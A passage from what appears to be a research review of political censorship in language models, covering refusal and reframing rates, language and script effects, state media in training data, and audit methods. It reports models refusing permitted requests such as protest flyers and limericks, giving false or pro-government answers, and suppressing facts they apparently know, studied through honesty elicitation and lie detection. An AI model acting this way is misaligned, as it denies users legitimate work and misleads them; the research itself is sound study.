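The results for the text models are weak evidence of a trend. Refusals rose before they fell, and reframing was already close to its maximum in the oldest model. With only 16 prompts, each refusal moves the rate by about six percentage points. If Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were equally likely to refuse, four refusals would all fall on the same model about one time in ten. Frank found that several large differences in a wider screen of models disappeared when the number of prompts rose from eight to 32. The 16 Chinese prompts were also all accusatory or provocative, so none tested how the models answer a neutral question.

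The scoring also adds uncertainty because it relied on one automated judge. In a related task, Gemini marked 43 answers as evasive, and a human reviewer agreed on only 14. It also marked two of Qwen3.5-9B's 16 answers as partial refusals, although the official count for that model is zero.

Yang and colleagues had far more data and better checks. They used 200 images on ten politically sensitive themes and asked about them in Chinese and English. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, assessed every response, and three human experts labelled a sample of 200 responses. Both judges missed more than half of the responses that most of the experts considered reframed, but when a judge did flag one, the experts usually agreed. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table. Gemini had the opposite problem, since it flagged political framing that people did not see.

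Four model generations are too few to establish a trend statistically (p = 0.083). The models also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture, so a change in Alibaba's policy is only one possible cause. The shift fits China's testing rules, which penalize unnecessary refusals but may not penalize pro-government answers, but neither study tested that explanation.

Newer models give longer answers, which leave more room for reframing. Excluding refusals, the median response grew from 203 characters in Qwen2-VL-7B to 806 in Qwen3.5-9B. Across the nine models in the study, about three-quarters of the reframed responses replaced a sensitive subject with a harmless one. One response called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center". A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of reframed responses.

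Reframing was concentrated on subjects the Chinese state restricts. On highly sensitive images, the seven Chinese models reframed 18.4% of responses and the two Western models 5.9%. On less sensitive images, such as a standard portrait of Mao, the rates were 3.5% and 0.4%. A general difference in ability or training data would more likely appear in both sets of images. The size of the overall gap between Chinese and Western models is less certain: about 3.2 to 1 in Claude's ratings and 1.6 to 1 in GPT-5.5's.

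The models reframed 36.5% of responses when the researchers named a person or event in text, compared with 9.8% when they showed an image of the same subject. A model can't reframe its answer about a person it fails to recognise in a photograph, so the lower rate doesn't mean that pictures make models more honest.

### Why the language of the question changes the answer

GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, answered all 32 of Frank's English prompts accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. It refused three of the 16 Chinese prompts. The parameters were the same for both languages, so the model still had the information when it refused. The language of the prompt had changed which response was most probable.

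Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in every model they tested. Chinese models reframed 7.1% of responses in English and 18.7% in Chinese, compared with 1.6% and 6.4% for the two Western models, Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama 3.2. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The English figure is 100% only because of how they selected the prompts, so the useful comparison is among the translations.

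Pre-training is one possible explanation, because Chinese text about Xinjiang or Taiwan contains a larger share of official phrases than English text. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model prompted in a given language relies more on the evidence and framing common in its training text in that language. This would explain why Pixtral and Llama also shifted, even though nobody has shown that their developers trained them to favour the Chinese government.

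Post-training may also explain why restrictions are weaker in some languages. Chinese companies have the most reason to write their censored examples in Chinese, because the Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A model trained on those examples might apply the restriction less reliably in other languages. Naseh and colleagues similarly suggest that R1's restrictions may be weaker in languages that received less attention in training.

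Imitation of Chinese web pages seems to explain slanted answers better than refusals, because news articles and encyclopedias do not contain refusals to discuss their subjects. GLM-Z1's refusals therefore look more like the result of post-training. But Phi-4-mini also refused 18.8% of Frank's Chinese prompts and none of the English ones, and Microsoft is not known to have been ordered to censor it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a difference between languages within one model cannot separate the two causes. A more informative test would be to ask a model the same questions in both languages before and after post-training.

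Models' answers also commonly change with the language of the prompt on subjects that no government restricts. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 social and political topics. The prompt's language accounted for about three times as much of the variation in political position as the choice of model did. Different wordings within one language produced even more variation, so an auditor needs to test several versions of each question before attributing a difference to language.

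Strongly trained positions may change less when the prompt changes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, DeepSeek's model kept its pro-government position on four issues involving China no matter how the researchers changed the prompt, while other models often reversed their positions on political questions. Removing refusals also does not remove the effect of language. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) compared original models with versions edited to no longer refuse, and found that bias in answers about Taiwan still varied across the three scripts tested.

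### Whether a model knows what it withholds

A model could give a wrong answer about Liu Xiaobo because its training suppresses the truth or because it never learned the truth. Here, a model "knows" a fact if it can state it under some conditions without being given it. Casademunt and colleagues designed a test for such knowledge in two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and Tiananmen. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers chose the 100 it answered least accurately. They used ten to adjust their methods and kept 90 for the test. To build a list of more than 1,500 correct facts, they collected 20 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, kept facts that appeared in at least three of them, and had another model check each fact. Each Qwen model then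 answered every question ten times, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash counted the facts the answers stated or contradicted.

A typical answer from Qwen3-32B contained 45% of the facts, and 37% of its answers contradicted at least one fact. When researchers asked the same question ten times, the model stated 69% of the facts correctly in more answers than it contradicted them. Asking again was therefore enough to recover much of the missing information.

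The researchers next tried honesty elicitation, which covers methods that make a model's answers more truthful. Showing 16 accurate answers to unrelated questions before each test question raised the share of facts Qwen3-32B stated in a single answer to 72%. It also cut the share of answers with a contradiction to 21%, which longer answers alone would not explain. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the best method was further training on examples of honesty, which raised the share of facts the model stated over ten answers from 26% to 73%.

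None of those examples concerned the restricted subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the model. But some of the improvement may have little to do with honesty. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations and retraining on ordinary instructions also helped, and both may just weaken the model's tendency to censor.

Larger models responded in the same way. The 16 examples raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-0528 from 15 to 77 on a 0-to-100 scale of accuracy and completeness. MiniMax-M2.5, made by the Chinese company MiniMax, rose from 27 to 75, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B rose from 27 to 51. GPT-4.1-mini scored 94, but it had an advantage because the list of facts came from its own answers.

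Casademunt and colleagues also tested lie detection, which tries to tell whether an answer is false without changing it. The simplest method worked best for Qwen3-32B. They showed the model its own answer as if another system had written it and asked whether it was accurate. Averaged over true and false answers, Qwen3-32B classified 86% correctly and the smaller model 83%, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1-mini. When the researchers instead asked directly whether the model's last answer had been inaccurate, accuracy fell to 75% for Qwen3-32B and 34% for the smaller model, which is worse than guessing.

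Linear probes trained to tell honest from dishonest answers on unrelated subjects reached 71% and 83%. This suggests that the models contain some internal information about whether a censored statement is true. All of these figures exclude partly correct answers, which are the hardest to judge and are common in reframing.

The researchers chose the 90 questions because they drew inaccurate answers, so the error rates are higher than a typical user would see. They also gave refusals a middling score when choosing questions, which favoured subjects on which Qwen3-32B gave false answers over those it always refused to discuss. The list of facts covers only what GPT-4.1-mini included, and AI models did all the checking.

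No method removed every falsehood. Even after the honesty training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking contradicted 20% of the facts over ten answers and never mentioned another 7%. It may still have been suppressing these facts, or it may never have learned them. The result would be the same if a developer had kept them out of the pre-training text.

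## How one state's restrictions reach models built elsewhere

An American company that offers no service in mainland China has no duties under the Interim Measures. It still needs Chinese text to train on, and the Chinese state has already shaped much of that text. Platforms delete some material, and people don't write other material for fear of the consequences. State media publish a great deal that anyone can read and copy for free. If most Chinese sentences about a Party congress repeat official phrases, a model trained on them will tend to repeat those phrases too, even if nobody orders the company to make it do so.

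### Two Chinese encyclopedias

In an early demonstration, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked since May 2015, with its domestic rival Baidu Baike, which was 16 times larger by 2019. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication, requires editors to register their real names, and accepts only government media as sources on national leaders and other sensitive subjects. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", Baidu Baike returned an error.

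They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case) and give similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. If each list is treated as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how closely the words are associated. For a word *t*, such as "democracy", the score was

*s*(*t*) = average of cos(*t*, *p*) − average of cos(*t*, *n*),

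where *p* runs over positive words and *n* over negative ones. The main positive words were synonyms of stability and prosperity, and the negative ones were synonyms of chaos and decline. Chinese propaganda uses this contrast to compare China with Western democracies.

Words about freedom scored 0.62 standard deviations lower in the embeddings trained on Baidu Baike than in those trained on Wikipedia. Words about democracy scored 0.50 lower and words about collective action, such as protests, 0.66 lower, while words about the Communist Party scored 1.05 higher. When the comparison used a general list of positive and negative words instead, the difference for freedom disappeared but the one for democracy remained.

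On that general list, dissidents had slightly more positive associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts think this is because Baidu Baike contains too little about them for the algorithm to associate them with anything. Although Wikipedia is much smaller, it had more links to two-thirds of the 18 people they checked. Deleting text may therefore leave a model with little information about a subject, whereas adding propaganda may give it positive or negative associations.

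The researchers then trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best type of program. But the Baidu Baike versions generally rated headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively, a problem that a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed. One of them gave a negative label to a headline in which Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does.

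The two encyclopedias also differ in ways unrelated to censorship, and Yang and Roberts acknowledge they cannot isolate the effect of censorship. It influences who becomes an editor and what editors know, so nobody can say what an uncensored Baidu Baike would contain.

### The same question in two scripts

In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) looked for the same effect in seven American models. They first searched Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, for content from 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media. They found content from 325.

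They then asked each model to "tell me about" a subject in the mainland's simplified characters and again in traditional ones. The wording was otherwise identical, so translation could not explain a difference in the answers. The subjects included 582 keywords that Chinese platforms had censored and the names of 500 political prisoners, with 491 ordinary nouns as a control. When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, but when asked in traditional characters it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

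The overall results are less clear than this example. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia, and it also correctly sorted 91% of news articles into Chinese state media and *The New York Times*. According to the classifier, four of the seven models gave answers that looked more censored in simplified characters. On a separate measure, four models expressed less opinion in simplified characters.

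However, some of the same models also differed on ordinary, uncensored nouns. Excluding those cases, only GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed an effect on the first measure, and only GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on the second, so no model showed a clean effect on both. Across all seven models, refusals were also more frequent in traditional characters (9,835 against 7,850), whereas training on censored mainland text would be expected to have the opposite effect. Ahmed and colleagues counted a difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias.

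The study is therefore good evidence that the script changes the answer, but weaker evidence that censorship is the reason. Ahmed and colleagues note that cultural differences and the amount of training text in each script could also explain the difference.

### Following state text into the models

Waight, Yang and colleagues traced particular texts from the Chinese state into training data in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, then added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both collections "state-coordinated media".

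They searched for this text in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training dataset made from Common Crawl. They counted every run of five consecutive words in each document and compared documents by the cosine similarity of their counts, which is 1 if the counts are identical and 0 if the documents share no five-word run. They accepted any score of 0.2 or higher as a match because web pages also contain menus and advertisements that were not in the original article.

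About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share rose to between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

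OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five of the companies' models had memorised state-coordinated text. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced the rest, or something very close. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as many as for a comparison set of common web phrases. These rates make it likely that the training data included some state media, but they do not measure how much, because the researchers chose phrases that a model was especially likely to memorise.

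The next experiment tested whether reading such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and gave separate copies further training on one of three sets of documents:

- news articles scripted by the state
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and dates
- ordinary Chinese web pages, without the state-coordinated ones.

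Every copy then received the same training in English in following instructions. GPT-4o compared the copies' answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with the original model's answers. In Chinese, the copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the copy trained on ordinary web pages. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democracy.

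This experiment is the best evidence that text alone can produce a pro-government slant, because the researchers controlled what text each copy was trained on. The effect may differ in size in commercial models. Llama was trained on the Chinese articles last, and later training tends to have more influence, whereas a commercial model is normally trained on them mixed with a huge amount of other text. The ordinary web pages also made answers more favourable, though less so, which suggests that some of the slant comes from Chinese-language text in general.

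The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to Japanese, which shares many characters with it. If commercial models learned from state media in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translating the answers so that readers could not tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. AI judges found the same pattern in GPT-4o and two Claude models, including on questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Party.

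The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in that country, so its own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models' responses were to its government in the local language compared with English. In countries with a free press, responses were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the local one. Using Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison did not change the pattern.

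This result is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media fits them all best. Messing, a co-author, repeated the audits on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers in the local language. All the newer models he tested were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

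Training data explains much less about models made in China. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek's R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions, in both English and Chinese. Pan and Xu found that refusals depended less on the language of the question than on whether the model came from China. If training data were the main cause, models from different countries should have given more similar answers in the same language.

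### How much training text comes from state media

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open collections of web pages that developers use to train language models. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages and named the dataset WorldStateMedia. They used ratings from State Media Monitor, a database of state media outlets, to separate outlets whose editorial line a government controls from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

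In the English collection, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Most of the increase came in two jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. From late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers blocking web crawlers.

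These percentages can mislead because they are shares of state media, which made up only 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Controlled outlets therefore accounted for about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025. Propaganda is still a very small share of English training text, but much of the public broadcasting that text once included is gone.

The result also depends on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

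State media are far more prominent in some smaller languages, where there is less other text to dilute them.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Part of that from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

About a tenth of all Uyghur pages came from government-controlled outlets. The label does not identify the government, so these pages are not necessarily all Chinese propaganda. The American-funded Radio Free Asia, which has reported extensively on the detention of Uyghurs, also counts as controlled under the 2025 ratings.

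Li and colleagues estimate that state media account for only 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, while Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of those in CulturaX to state media. The two studies used different datasets, and Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also found state text copied by other sites. State media can also influence a model's answers through web search. Li and colleagues found that retrieving text from a country's outlets shifted answers towards that country's territorial claims.

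### Requests to criticise governments

The discussion above concerns the slant of a model's answers. The Oversight Board study of July 2026 looked mainly at refusals and tested whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism at home.

The Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. It chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each jurisdiction, it chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. The testers made seven requests in English about each target and repeated each request five times. This produced 13,524 responses, not counting technical failures.

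Two of the requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% for the restrictive ones. They refused flyers more often than limericks. Refusal rates differed widely between models, as these seven show.

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
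|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The figures for individual models call for some caution because the Oversight Board's report is inconsistent about some of them. For example, according to its text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused these requests, but its breakdown for Taiwan lists a 25% refusal rate for the model.

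Three more requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support, or gave people good reasons to protest. The models refused these requests 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. They also refused requests for material that justified or satirised violence at similar rates, 94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. Restrictive laws were therefore not associated with a general reluctance to discuss a country's politics.

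When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, and more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick showed both patterns, and often cited human rights abuses as grounds for withholding support. Its answers evidently did not reflect the restrictive governments' view of themselves, even though they discouraged protest.

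### What could explain the refusals

Models could have learned from training data that criticising certain rulers is dangerous. English-language articles about Thailand's king often mention people imprisoned for insulting him, which would explain why Gemini 3 Pro cited the lèse-majesté law when it refused. A shortage of critical text is a less convincing explanation, because the Oversight Board asked its questions in English, and English criticism of Xi Jinping and the Saudi crown prince is plentiful.

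Several of the results are consistent with caution about the user's safety. Among responses that advised against protesting, 57% of the 232 for restrictive jurisdictions mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 for permissive ones. The flyer request may have encouraged this because it began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably assume that the user was there and might be arrested for handing out the flyer. The Oversight Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China, but its request did not describe that situation. The testers connected from Australia, but a model does not receive a user's location unless the surrounding software provides it.

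Concern for safety does not fully explain the models' behavior, however. Turkey outlaws insulting the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdoğan that the testers requested. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. Claude may be reacting to how contentious a place seems, regardless of its laws.

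Company policy probably explains why some models avoid political opinions altogether. The Oversight Board published no replies from the six companies to its findings, but it cites policies they had already published. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to be "politically even-handed", and xAI says that it aims to "maximize" users' control. These policies fit the results on opinion questions, which the Claude models often declined and Grok almost always answered. But an even-handed policy should produce similar refusal rates for all leaders, so it cannot by itself explain the gap in refusal rates for flyers. Several models cited a rule against criticising any world leader and then criticised one from a permissive country.

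Deliberate restriction is most plausible for DeepSeek on China, since Chinese law requires it. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about the Chinese authorities were favourable, as were 84% of R1's 56. R1 was favourable to the Turkish authorities only 2% of the time, so it is not favourable to governments in general. There is no comparable evidence that an American company restricted its model to please Thailand or Saudi Arabia, though one that wanted to do business there would have a motive.

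The study cannot distinguish among these explanations because it examined only the models' outputs, and a model's stated reasons for refusing are unreliable. Besides having restrictive laws, the five jurisdictions are more dangerous places to protest and have less press freedom, so all of the explanations predict roughly the same refusals. The testers turned off the cloud providers' optional safety filters, so those filters are an unlikely cause.

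Two changes to the test would better separate the explanations. If refusals disappeared when the request placed both the user and the protest in Brisbane, safety concerns would be the likely reason. Testing Llama before and after post-training would help show whether Meta's own choices created the gap.

### Whether an effect without an order is censorship

The Oversight Board calls this possible spread of speech restrictions "censorship-by-proxy", and Ahmed and colleagues call the effect of censored training text "censorship bias". There is a good argument for using the word "censorship", because the Chinese state ordered the removal of the original texts, and a student in Toronto who reads a softened answer about Xinjiang loses the same information whether a regulator or a dataset is responsible. A definition that counted only orders to the model's developer would also exclude a state that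 shaped foreign models through its media for decades.

The argument against calling this censorship is that the same process operates where nobody has suppressed anything. Waight and colleagues found signs that official vaccination schedules also influence models' answers, especially in languages spoken mostly within one country. A health ministry that publishes clear advice is not censoring anyone. If every slant inherited from training text counted as censorship, the word would no longer distinguish a government that bans a subject from one that writes about it a lot.

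The second argument is stronger if the definition requires compulsion, because nobody orders OpenAI to train on censored text. There would be compulsion if a government told a company to leave the slant in place, or made access to its market depend on doing so. A state that deliberately wrote propaganda for AI crawlers to collect would be manipulating the model, which can do as much damage as censorship but involves no order to the developer. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, but warn that their findings give governments a reason to try influencing models deliberately.

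DeepSeek cannot lawfully remove restrictions that Chinese regulators require for its mainland service, but Meta and Anthropic are free to correct a slant they picked up by accident, if they look for it.

The Oversight Board recommends that companies check for restrictive speech norms at every stage, from the choice of training data to the finished product. It also wants them to publish government requests about their models' output, as Google does for search, and to set out in advance how they will respond to requests that conflict with human rights law. The Board says businesses that build on a model should get documentation of its restrictions.

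Publishing government requests would expose official pressure but would not address the data route, which involves no request. The Oversight Board also wants users to be told when a law has shaped an answer, but a company can do this only if it knows that the law had that effect. For most of the refusals in the study, nobody outside the companies knows whether a law was the cause, and perhaps nobody inside them does either.

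## Measuring censorship by questioning a model

Companies rarely publish their filters or training examples, so most of what outsiders know about censorship in language models comes from audits, which systematically test a model's answers to a chosen set of questions. An audit can show fairly reliably that a model treats some subjects differently from others. To show that a government caused the difference, the auditor must also rule out safety rules, training data, company policy and chance as explanations, and many published audits rule out only some of these.

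### Choosing the questions

An auditor needs questions on subjects that a state probably restricts. It is better to draw these from a record compiled before the test, because choosing questions that the model has already refused would be circular. Pan and Xu used three sources: events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015.

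Records like these go out of date. The Wikipedia list can't include anything that became sensitive after 2015. The records also show what the state removed from websites, which may differ from what a company removes from a chatbot.

The wording of a question also matters. Pan and Xu note that a model might respond differently if a question calls Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist" rather than an "artist". For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank therefore wrote four prompts, ranging from neutral to provocative, on each of eight subjects.

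A refusal rate on sensitive questions means little by itself, because some models avoid politics everywhere. The auditor therefore adds matched questions, which have the same form but concern a comparable subject that the state does not restrict. Frank paired Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings of students at Kent State University in the United States, and Xinjiang with the American internment of Japanese Americans. The measure of interest is the gap between the two refusal rates:

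*G* = *r*ₛ − *r*ₘ,

where *r*ₛ is the share of sensitive questions the model refuses and *r*ₘ is the share of matched questions it refuses. A model that refuses 40% of the sensitive questions and 35% of the matched ones has a gap of 5 points and is probably just cautious about politics. If it refuses 40% and 2%, the gap is 38 points and needs another explanation.

Matched questions can fail as a comparison if the restriction also affects the answers to them. CEIAS asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to the Chinese government's messaging in about one in three answers and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes without mentioning the country they were asked about. An auditor who used such questions as the comparison would underestimate the gap between restricted and matched answers, so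 it helps to include some matched questions on less political subjects.

### Asking the questions and scoring the answers

The auditor should ask each question in several languages. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, scored how far models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a test in Spanish alone would have found almost no censorship.

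Auditors also need to be careful about how they access the model. In an app, they have to save the text while it is on screen, as AIthropology Lab did with DeepSeek's reasoning before it disappeared.

An auditor who queries a model through an API should keep the error messages. Frank excluded eight of 46 models because they returned too many errors, and notes that the errors from several Qwen services are consistent with a filter. If a filter caused them, treating the errors as missing data removed some of the most heavily censored services from the results.

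Each answer then needs separate scores for refusal, omission and reframing, because a count of refusals leaves out the other two. Refusal is also the easiest to score. Two people independently classified 128 Chinese-language answers for Frank, and they agreed perfectly on which were refusals. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.79 for propaganda, 0.68 for accuracy and only 0.40 for evasion.

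Most audits are too large for people to score every answer. Pan and Xu used a program that counted a reply as a refusal if it was within a 100-character limit and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". Its labels matched human and AI evaluations more than 90% of the time. But a high match rate can be misleading when refusals are rare. If a model refuses 3% of questions, a program that never detects a refusal is still right 97% of the time. Auditors should therefore check how many true refusals the program catches and how many ordinary answers it wrongly flags.

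Suppose the program catches a share *a* of true refusals and wrongly flags a share *b* of other answers. The measured refusal rate is then *b* + (*a* − *b*)*r*, where *r* is the true rate. The first *b* cancels when the auditor subtracts one group from the other, which leaves

measured gap = (*a* − *b*) × true gap.

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.05, a true gap of 40 points would appear as 34. Scoring errors that are equally common in both groups therefore make the measured gap smaller but cannot create one.

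AI judges may not meet that condition. In Frank's comparison, the judges agreed almost perfectly on answers about Tiananmen but often split two or three ways on answers about the Uyghurs. Some models also refused to classify answers on Chinese political subjects, which limits the choice of judge. People need to check a sample from each group, sensitive and matched.

### Pan and Xu's comparison of nine models

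Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2). They ran the tests in 2023 and 2025, asking 145 questions in simplified Chinese, then in English for every model except Ernie Bot. They aimed for 100 conversations with each model and asked the questions in a new random order each time. One refusal may make the next more likely, and random ordering spreads that effect across the questions but does not remove it.

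In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The models ranked differently on accuracy. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 8.3% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and between 6% and 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu included in this comparison. BaiChuan may have made few errors because it answered so rarely. If the 8.3% is a share of all its replies, about 21% of its non-refusals were completely inaccurate. The accuracy scorer, which agreed with people 83% of the time, was less reliable than the refusal scorer.

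The difference in refusals is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 126 ways to choose four models out of nine, so if country of origin made no difference, the four Chinese models would have the four highest refusal rates less than 1% of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher because three of the American models come from OpenAI and two are versions of Llama 2, so they are not fully independent.

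Censored training text may explain why a model's origin affects its refusals. The language of the question affected refusals much less than origin did, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because habits that a model learns from Chinese text can carry over into its English answers.

Chinese models may also differ from American ones because their makers have less computing power or customers who want different things. If so, the gap should be similar on harmless questions. To test this, Pan and Xu picked the 30 least sensitive of their 145 questions, excluding any about dissidents or repression, and confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each. The Chinese models refused these far less often, and the gap with the American models was much smaller.

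Pan and Xu compared the 30 less sensitive questions with all 145, which include those 30, so the comparison understates the contrast. For example, if DeepSeek refused 36% of all the questions and 10% of the less sensitive ones, it would have refused about 43% of the other 115. The gap between the two separate groups would then be 33 points instead of 26.

Release dates provide some further evidence. Among the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused the least and was the only one released before the Interim Measures, though Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the lower rate. ChatGLM still refused more than any of the American models, so the Measures cannot account for the whole difference between the countries.

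Pan and Xu consider regulation a likely cause but do not claim to have proved it. They compared existing models that differ in many ways, and nobody changed the rules for only some companies. Stronger evidence might come from comparing two versions of one company's model that differ only in whether the company had to file them with the regulator.

### Finding what an answer leaves out

To detect omissions, an auditor has to decide what a complete answer would include. Noels and colleagues did this by comparing answers from 14 models. They used 156,486 responses to "Tell me about" requests on 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. An AI judge recorded whether each answer credited or accused the person in relation to human rights, the UN's development goals or international crimes. If a point appeared in answers from at least 80% of the models, the researchers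 counted its absence from an answer as soft censorship.

Only 3.3% of the responses were refusals. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen refused questions about people born in China more often than questions about others. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often omitted points that most other models made.

The 80% rule has a serious weakness for measuring state-mandated censorship. Three of the 14 models are Chinese. If all three left out a fact and the other 11 included it, only 79% of the models would have mentioned it. The method would then record no omission, even though a rule binding every Chinese company would produce this pattern. The method can detect an omission only if at least one Chinese model mentions the fact or is excluded from the count because it refuses to answer.

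The study also had few Chinese cases to judge. For criminal accusations in English, the models reached a consensus on only nine of the 57 figures born in China, so each person changed a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. People born in China can include both officials and dissidents, and a censor would want to hide very different things about each group. Models that gave shorter answers also tended to omit more, and Noels and colleagues did not adjust for length.

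Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with its written reasoning. Through the model's API, they asked R1, almost always in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles, presenting each as a social issue in China. The API blocked only 12 topics (1.9%) outright, returning the error "Content Exists Risk" for four and nothing for eight.

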